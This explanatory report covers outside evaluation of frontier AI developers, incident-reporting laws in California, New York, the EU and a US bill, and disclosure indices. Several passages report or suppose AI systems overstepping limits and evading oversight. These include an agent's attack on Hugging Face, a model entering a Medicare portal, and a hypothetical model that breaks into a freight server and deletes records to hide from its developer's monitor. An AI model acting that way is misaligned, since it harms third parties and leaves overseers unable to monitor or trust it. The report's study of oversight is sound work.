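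Outside assessors' funding is growing faster than their staff. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how models perform on professional tasks, grew from 8 employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still told CNBC that the sector was "not robust enough right now". New staff take time to train, and many people who already have the skills work for the developers.

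### The September pledges and the November agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research had its own reasons to welcome this, as its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models come too late to catch incidents like the Hugging Face attack. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

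OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quote the terms at length. Two of the assessments concern reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model earns rewards for its results. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Duration | Payment | Publication |
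|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, reasoning and rewards from training, monitoring systems, approved staff | Four months, with a team of six | Not reported | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions; may explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records, for that run | Not reported | Not reported | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
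| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not reported | Findings, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not reported | Not reported | Some findings as work proceeds; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

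The gap in the payment column is a concern, given what happened in Gujarat. OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment, so an overseer should ask each of the four assessors whether it accepted and, if so, what share of its income came from the payment.

The four organizations do different jobs. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Transluce is mostly confirming the quality of OpenAI's own tests. METR and Apollo can also run their own experiments. Goodfire's work looks more like supplementation, since it lends OpenAI expertise to fix its models, and Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that it seems a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain a separate company, but OpenAI might still buy it, so OpenAI isn't an ordinary client. Goodfire's help may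 well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as a fourth independent opinion.

METR has the most freedom to choose its questions but the narrowest scope. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for a single training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. OpenAI may rebut this allegation in court, but a review of the company's incident records would have provided direct evidence about it.

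### What Apollo may publish

Apollo has explained its terms in the most detail. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests can't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. One report will cover the first claim and a second will cover the other three. Both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

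OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may also redact confidential information from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not withhold or redact anything simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because the best evidence of a flaw in a monitor will usually be confidential. A neutral reader with access to both the redacted and unredacted reports could check whether the redactions mostly remove unfavourable findings.

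Apollo can at least tell readers how the redactions affected its argument. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. METR and Redwood Research didn't have that right when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers couldn't disclose on their own authority what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI's terms have clearly improved on this point.

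The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can search the monitoring records for a gap and publish what it finds. If it can't get those records, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the outage. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say that it asked and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's statement.

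This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and a rumour in an official report could do real damage. But OpenAI learns from a request for attestation what somebody said. If only three people knew about the weekend, OpenAI also learns roughly who said it. An engineer who foresees this may decide not to mention the monitor at all.

OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone outside that group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The people most likely to approach an assessor uninvited are those with information their managers haven't passed on, and under this rule the company would know they were sharing it. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers a few weeks before. Two of them blamed their contacts with outside evaluators,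 and one says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes that account.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Much of the criticism compares the agreements with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Employees can read the company's internal messages and ask colleagues in other teams what went wrong, but the assessors can't read those messages, and the company chooses most of the people they may speak to. According to Mother Jones, in many cases it also approves each member of the assessor's team. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, contrasts employee-level access with "being hired to do a specific job", and thinks OpenAI has quietly dropped the promise. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices.

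OpenAI cites the lack of standards and says it plans to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for turning informal remarks into official statements. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

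The reply is partly fair, and OpenAI is opening training records that outsiders rarely see. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who finds METR's scope extremely narrow, still calls the four projects reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why the access falls short of what was promised, because the promise included a standard. METR had described that standard in October, when it asked for roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have.

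Readers will be able to tell fairly soon whether the access is deepening. Transluce's next assessment, planned for early 2027, is supposed to include more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a broader review of monitoring, but not yet on its scope. If the review goes ahead and METR can choose whom it interviews, its access will be meaningfully deeper. A second round on the same terms would suggest that the pilot's terms have become standard.

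### Anthropic's two arrangements

Anthropic has gone further on access. A METR team has worked inside the company since October, and Anthropic has also arranged for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work. It says it does so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. CNBC reports that METR and other nonprofits planned to pay for their pilots themselves.

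Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, unlike most evaluators. Its position still resembles the one Koivula and Tlaie warn about, because it expects to invest so much in this work that it would have much to lose if its relationship with the company it assesses soured. If a harsh finding put that relationship at risk, L in the inequality would be large, and q would depend on whether anyone else could re-check the result.

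METR could do some of that re-checking, because it already has access to Anthropic and doesn't depend on the company's fees. Anthropic could ask METR to repeat a random sample of Faculty's tests each quarter and let it publish how often its results differ from Faculty's. This would take some of METR's scarce staff time, but far less than a second full assessment. It would also bring to AI the re-checking used in the Gujarat trial, which a central fund can't supply.

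## Reporting incidents and dangerous capabilities to authorities

Better access and more independence help an assessor find a danger and describe it honestly. But she can't order a developer to stop using a model, and she usually reports her findings to the developer first. Only an authority can compel a developer to act, and it can do so only if it knows about the danger. California, New York and the European Union have therefore made some reports compulsory.

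### The parts of a reporting duty

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, break a reporting duty into a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for missing it. They argue that without all four, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. A legislator also has to decide who must report, what the report should contain and who may read it.

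The most important part of a reporting rule is the event that triggers a report. California requires one when a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured. An official can easily tell whether that has happened, but the report comes only after the harm. Requiring developers to report when a model tries to evade oversight would give an earlier warning, though honest engineers might disagree about whether a particular case counts.

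A reporting deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. A fifteen-day deadline can run from the event, from the day the company notices it, or from the day its lawyers conclude that it meets the legal definition, and these dates may be months apart.

The agency that receives a report has to be able to use it. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which has experience warning the public, while New York is setting up an office inside its financial regulator, which has experience supervising companies. A company will describe an attack more fully if the report is confidential, so that rivals and criminals can't request a copy.

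### Four texts compared

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The table below uses the terms of the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act's wording comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

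The EU's AI Act requires serious-incident reports from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act requires providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

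Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the U.S. House of Representatives bill *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June 2026, and it was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act with Code of Practice | AI Incident Reporting Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
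| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Act enforceable; Code voluntary | In a House committee as of July 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers designated by the Commerce Department |
| Triggers | Tampering with or theft of weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same four | Disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | Attempts to evade human control; theft or attempted theft of weights; dangerous capabilities; some near misses |
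| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Secretary of Commerce, who informs Congress |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or ongoing risk; Congress hears of those cases within 48 hours of Commerce |
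| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that one occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | When it learns that its model was involved | When it knows or reasonably believes that the activity occurred |
| First report | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | The same | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model, response, advice to authorities | Description, date of discovery, suspected cause, risk to security or safety |
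| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | The same, with summaries from 2028 | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Exempt from disclosure, with limits on use against the developer |
| Capability reports | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | Notice that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold; risk report at release | Within 7 days |
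| Near misses | Only deception that meets the fourth trigger | The same | Only as background to a serious incident | Yes, if luck or an outsider prevented the harm |
| Unreleased models | Yes | Yes, with a link to New York | Uncertain | Yes, if designated |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2 million per violation, for each day it continues |

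Differences in which incidents must be reported matter more than differences in deadlines. Suppose a man poisons his neighbour by following a model's instructions. A signatory to the EU Code would probably have ten days to report the death. Under California's SB 53, the developer would have nothing to report, because nobody stole the weights, the developer didn't lose control of the model, and the model didn't deceive the developer. One death also falls below the law's threshold for a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

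Penalties also differ more than their stated maximums do. A developer that filed a report 30 days late would owe at most $1 million for that violation under SB 53, but could owe $60 million under the federal bill. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require all frontier developers to report incidents, but their civil penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. New York had planned fines ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

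The Code requires a company to report an incident in stages. The first report covers the basic facts, updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the root cause can wait for a final report, due within 60 days of resolution. This is sensible given the short deadlines, since a company can rarely explain an incident two days after learning of it. The two state laws allow a developer to amend its first report but don't require it to.

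Moran's bill has a rival in Congress, the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Act would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, and three of the four triggers for such an incident do not require harm. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that the reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce.

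### Warnings before an event

Developers can report a dangerous capability to an authority before anyone has used it, but they can report an incident only after something has happened. In the earlier hospital case, the unguarded model took control of a copied network in 6 of 20 attempts. No real hospital was affected, so the developer would have had no incident to report in California or New York.

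California and New York would hear about such a finding more slowly. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the hospital test were part of such an assessment and the developer ran it just after sending a summary, the state might wait nearly three months for the result. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, while New York's office has to agree to the change.

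In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model reaches this threshold when its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The notification gives the Commission early notice that a powerful model exists, but little information about what it can do. Signatories to the Code explain the risks in a Model Report, which they must give the AI Office by the time they put the model on the market.

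Moran's bill is the only one of the four that would require developers to report the discovery of a dangerous capability on its own. This includes capabilities that could materially enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or help people obtain weapons they otherwise couldn't. Developers would also have to report evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up AI research, if they believe this could seriously affect security. For the hospital test, the seven days would start when the developer knew or reasonably believed that the model had such a capability.

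A duty this broad could produce many repetitive reports. If "could materially enable" covers doubtful cases, such as Anthropic's precautionary CB-1 judgements about known weapons, developers would have to report nearly every new frontier model, and officials might overlook the report that describes something new. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by asking developers to state what has changed since their last report.

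Capability reports depend on internal evaluation even more than incident reports do. A victim or a journalist may expose an attack that the developer missed, but outsiders rarely see an unreleased model. A company that never runs the hospital test has no findings to report from it, so a duty to report capabilities needs a minimum testing requirement.

### Near misses and unreleased models

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report near misses on their own. They include data on a near miss only when it is likely connected to a serious incident, and they can leave that data out of the first report. According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the AI Act in 2026 and found that neither law requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to add up related incidents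 that are each too small to count.

SB 53's fourth trigger comes closest to covering dangerous capabilities, because it doesn't require harm. It applies when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. However, the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Moran's bill has a clause on near misses, but it applies only when something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented serious harm. If a hacker steals a password to the model weights and fails only because his internet connection drops, the company would have to report it. If the company's last working safeguard stops him after four others have failed, this clause wouldn't apply, although the bill's separate clause on attempted theft probably would. The rule avoids penalising developers for safeguards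 that work. But for dangers without their own clause, officials wouldn't learn how often only a developer's last safeguard prevented serious harm.

SB 53 covers unreleased models because it defines frontier models by their training, and its report form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The RAISE Act uses the same definition but applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model that exists only on servers in California. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. If the unreleased model is a new version of one already sold in Europe, the Code's broad definition of "model" could cover it.

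### A test that reaches a stranger's server

Suppose a developer in San Francisco with an office in New York has signed the EU Code. On Monday 1 March 2027, it tells an unreleased model to attack a practice network, but a wrong setting leaves the model connected to the internet. The model guesses a password, enters a Dutch freight company's server and copies some files. No one is hurt and the server keeps running. An engineer reads the logs on Friday 5 March and realises what happened.

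California requires no incident report because the weights are safe, nobody is injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion. New York uses the same triggers, so its much shorter deadline makes no difference.

Suppose the logs also show that the model deleted records to keep the developer's monitor from noticing. The test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer, so the exception for evaluations probably wouldn't apply. The developer would still have to judge whether the deletion showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer decided on Friday that the deletion did, its report would be due in New York by 8 March and in California by 20 March. Both deadlines depend on the developer's own judgement, and it has the most to lose from finding that the risk increased.

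The Code gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would be due by 10 March. The developer could argue that a few copied files don't make a breach serious, or that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model. The Act's definitions also take precedence over the Code's where the two differ, and its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that wanted to stay silent could use these arguments to justify doing so, though a careful one would report the breach anyway.

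If Moran's bill were law and covered the model, the developer would probably have to report by 12 March, because the model tried to gain unauthorised access to a system. The bill exempts behaviour that arises solely from a test designed to elicit it, if the model isn't in production and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do there. That exemption probably wouldn't apply, because the developer designed this test to elicit attacks on a practice network, not on a stranger's server. If the stolen password still worked and the risk was serious, Commerce would have to set the developer a shorter deadline and tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees within 48 hours of receiving the report.

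None of the four texts requires the developer to tell the freight company, though data-protection law might if the files contained personal information. An overseer who wants the freight company to change its password should write a separate duty to notify it.

Events like this one are no longer rare. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A law that required reports only after an injury would leave officials unaware of most such cases, even though a testing error at one company could easily recur at another.

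### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case shows how much time can pass before any reporting deadline starts to run. On 18 June, one of OpenAI's models gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Between 44 and 74 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, depending on when in August it found out. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to notify the government. The September notice would have met a 15-day deadline that started at discovery if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August. The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, the bill's seven days and New York's 72 hours would all have required an earlier notice. Even if OpenAI had reported within an hour of discovery, Australia would have been uninformed for at least 44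 days.

In this case, better monitoring could have saved more time than a shorter deadline. Detecting the access within a week would have saved at least 37 days, while cutting a deadline from 15 days to 3 saves at most 12. A deadline that runs from discovery also never begins if the company doesn't detect the incident and nobody tells it.

If every report gave both the date of the event and the date of discovery, authorities could compare how long different developers take to notice their own incidents. Of these two dates, SB 53 calls for only the date of the incident, and Moran's bill expressly calls for only the date of discovery. An authority could also count the reporting deadline from when reasonable monitoring would have revealed the event, but someone, perhaps an outside assessor, would then have to judge what the developer's monitoring should have caught.

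SB 53 lets California's officials pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. Even if OpenAI had owed California a report in this case, the law set out no process for sharing it with the Australian government.

### Who can rely on a law of their own

Australia isn't unusual in this. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that weren't home to a frontier developer. They excluded the United States and China. Their working paper, with data up to 30 July 2026, has 105 records on serious incident reporting. Of these, 27 are operative provisions that require or recommend a report of some kind, and 78 are confirmed absences, where they looked for a provision and found none. The records don't correspond to countries, so these figures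 don't mean that a quarter of the jurisdictions have a reporting law.

Ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law covers two of them, France and Germany. Some of the others have many AI rules on other subjects. Australia has 45 provisions across the four areas studied, but only two are on incident reporting. The United Arab Emirates has 32, and none are on incident reporting.

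Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are European, and the third applies to the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts. South Korea has binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, but its incident-reporting duty applies to financial companies. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample is currently legally required to report serious AI incidents. Most of the governments in the study therefore rely on developers to report voluntarily or on another government to inform them.

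A country without a frontier developer can still impose a reporting duty on companies that sell models there. Brazil's proposed AI law would do this, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years. The duty would be harder to enforce against a foreign company than in California or the EU, especially if the country's market is small enough for the company to leave without losing much revenue.

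### What aviation gained by limiting punishment

Aviation has long experience with reports of events in which nobody was hurt. In 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and nearly hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Six weeks after the near miss, in December, a TWA airliner also descended too early and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

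The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national safety reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they share what they learn. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

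The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot filed a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have been found in violation during the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

This arrangement increases reports because it lowers the cost of making one. In the earlier example, a company discloses only if D < p × F. Suppose that lawsuits and enforcement prompted by the report account for 6 of the 10 that disclosure costs. If the law removes that 6, the company will report when the chance of discovery is above 0.08, instead of 0.2.

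Protection also lets some people escape consequences they would otherwise have faced. If p is 0.3, the company in this example would have reported without any protection, so the authority gives up 6 in legal consequences and learns nothing extra. Someone harmed by the event may also find it harder to prove what happened.

Moran's bill would give developers that file reports broader protection than aviation rules give pilots. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it in a civil or criminal case, and no government could use its contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. Officials could still use the report to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and a court could still hold the developer liable on independently obtained evidence. But the bill makes no exception for deliberate violations or for incidents in which people died.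 SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but doesn't restrict how the state may use them against the developer.

Anonymity also works less well in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models. If California's yearly summary described an agent breaking into a platform for sharing AI models, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, most readers could name the developer. A summary vague enough to conceal the company might leave out what other developers need to know. Limits on how officials and courts use a report will therefore have to provide most of the protection in AI.

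An AI law could copy aviation's limits more closely by protecting prompt reports of unintentional near misses while leaving deaths, serious injuries and deliberate violations open to ordinary enforcement. In the freight company case, the developer could then report the wrong setting without creating evidence against itself, and officials could warn other developers to check their own tests. If the developer waited three months after discovering the break-in, it would lose the protection, as a pilot does after ten days.

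## Publishing reports that outsiders can check

A confidential report gets only as much scrutiny as a few busy officials can give it. When a developer publishes its findings, academics, customers and rivals that run similar tests can look for mistakes too. In August 2026, for example, readers could compare the accounts that OpenAI and the AI Security Institute had each published of the British cyber tests in which models had gone beyond the simulated network. Publication also lets a hospital ask a supplier about a weakness described in its system card, or a legislator notice that a type of incident falls outside every reporting law.

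Outsiders can also check whether a company keeps a promise it has published. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. Reviewers could document the change because the companies had published their pledges, but the reviewers could only criticise it. Anthropic kept its C+ grade and its first place in the index.

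### What a checkable report contains

To check a finding, a reader needs to know what the company claims, which version of the model it tested, how it ran the test and with what access. She also needs the result, its limits and a list of what the company removed before publication. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a template that covers most of this. They drew it up from 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviews with ten experts. An audit card describes six things:

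- Who did the work, including their expertise and track record.
- What they evaluated, for what purpose, and what would make the result out of date.
- How they ran the evaluation and interpreted the scores.
- What access, computing power, time and money they had.
- How the company chose them and who paid.
- Who reviewed the work, and where readers can send corrections.

For each of these, the writer should justify the choices, state the assumptions and admit the limits. A developer can publish the card separately or add the same information to a system card. The template has no entry for redactions, so an overseer who adopts it should add one covering what the company removed and whether the missing material could change the conclusion.

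Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and February 2025. For each part of the template, a report received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Only three reports gave any information about how the company chose the people involved, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly described people hired as a human comparison group rather than the assessors.

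None of the 20 reports specified what would make its findings out of date. This is a serious gap when developers retrain models every few weeks. A useful card might say that a result no longer applies once the developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool or changes a filter. A customer could then tell from the release notes whether a reassuring result still applied.

### One system card, item by item

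Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a reader can check in practice. One of its main claims is that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, the threshold at which a model could replace a scarce specialist in developing a new chemical or biological weapon.

| Item | What Anthropic reports | What a reader can check | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model falls short of CB-2, with some uncertainty | Whether the definition of CB-2 has changed since earlier documents | That Anthropic would recognise a model that crossed it |
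| Version | Many tests used an earlier version without the usual safeguards | Almost nothing, because customers can't use that version | That it was as capable as the released model |
| Method | Virology tests, expert ratings and a 16-hour planning exercise | Whether these tests bear on the claim | That staff ran them as described |
| Access and resources | Participants generally had web search and research tools | Whether a real team would have more time or better tools | That a more skilled tester couldn't have drawn out more |
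| Result | 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks; 0.58 on multiple-choice questions | Whether each score passes the company's mark | The scores themselves |
| Limits | The model sometimes refused or underperformed | Whether the conclusion goes further than the evidence | That the refusals made little difference |

Even a precise score can be hard to interpret without knowing which version of the test was used. Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 when Anthropic updated the multiple-choice questions, so Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 looks like an improvement on the first figure but a decline from the second.

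Customers with access to Mythos 5.1 could write their own virology questions and publish the scores, although the model's remaining safeguards might block some answers. They would need to recruit specialists to repeat the planning exercise. They couldn't check Anthropic's figure for how often the model worked around a safety control, because only the company has the logs. Most readers can therefore judge Anthropic's reasoning but can't verify its facts. METR's reviewers were in the same position when they assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report from the text alone.

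### Scoring companies on disclosure

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main model and how they build, release and monitor it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the computing power used in training, who tested the model before release and its whistleblower policy. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and then settled their disagreements. Each company could respond before the scores became final.

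The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has. They often described their safety tests, but rarely in enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

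The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, partly because the test became harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers deliberately made several others harder to satisfy. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used in training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined in 2025 while documented incidents rose, but a decline measured with different indicators is weak evidence of how much companies' behaviour changed.

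The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practices as well as disclosure. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed public evidence, along with survey answers from the five companies that responded. Each expert graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The index uses evidence up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face.

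| Developer | Safety Index: overall (out of 4.3) | Safety Index: information sharing | Change in Transparency Index score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | −5 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B− | −14 |
| Google (DeepMind in the Safety Index) | C (2.01) | B− | −6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | −29 |

The information-sharing grade also covers things other than openness. Its indicators include whether a company completed the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company that published all its test results could therefore still lose marks for not endorsing the statement.

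### Why a high score doesn't show that the statements are true

The Transparency Index awards a point when a company publishes a sufficiently specific statement. Its two scorers may agree that the statement is present without knowing whether it is accurate. A company can also earn a point for disclosing that it lacks a figure, such as its energy use, if it names the supplier that has it. Staufer and colleagues likewise scored only how thoroughly a report described its process. A report could receive full marks for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed it and explained why.

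The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but doesn't describe them.

An outside auditor could supply some of the missing evidence by checking a random sample of a company's statements. Suppose a company has published 80 factual statements about its safety work, and the auditor picks 20 at random and confirms all of them from internal records. A reader could then be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the 80 are false. A single audit of this kind can support confidence in more statements when the company has published more, so here disclosure and auditing complement each other.

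### What enforcement added in securities markets

Companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish audited accounts for decades, so researchers can study what happens when the rules change. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2016) examined two EU directives, one against market abuse and one on transparency. Member states adopted them at different times, partly because their legislative procedures differed, so the study could separate the directives' effects from general market trends. It measured liquidity, or how easily and cheaply investors can trade a share. Liquidity tends to be higher when investors have less reason to fear that someone else knows more than they do.

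Liquidity rose after the directives took effect, and rose more in countries that implemented them strictly and already had strong regulators. The directives didn't help countries with weak regulation catch up. Leuz (2011), in a summary also titled *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, suggests that whatever had weakened regulation in those countries before was probably still doing so. He also cautions that the study didn't measure the costs of regulation, so it can't show that the directives were worth having.

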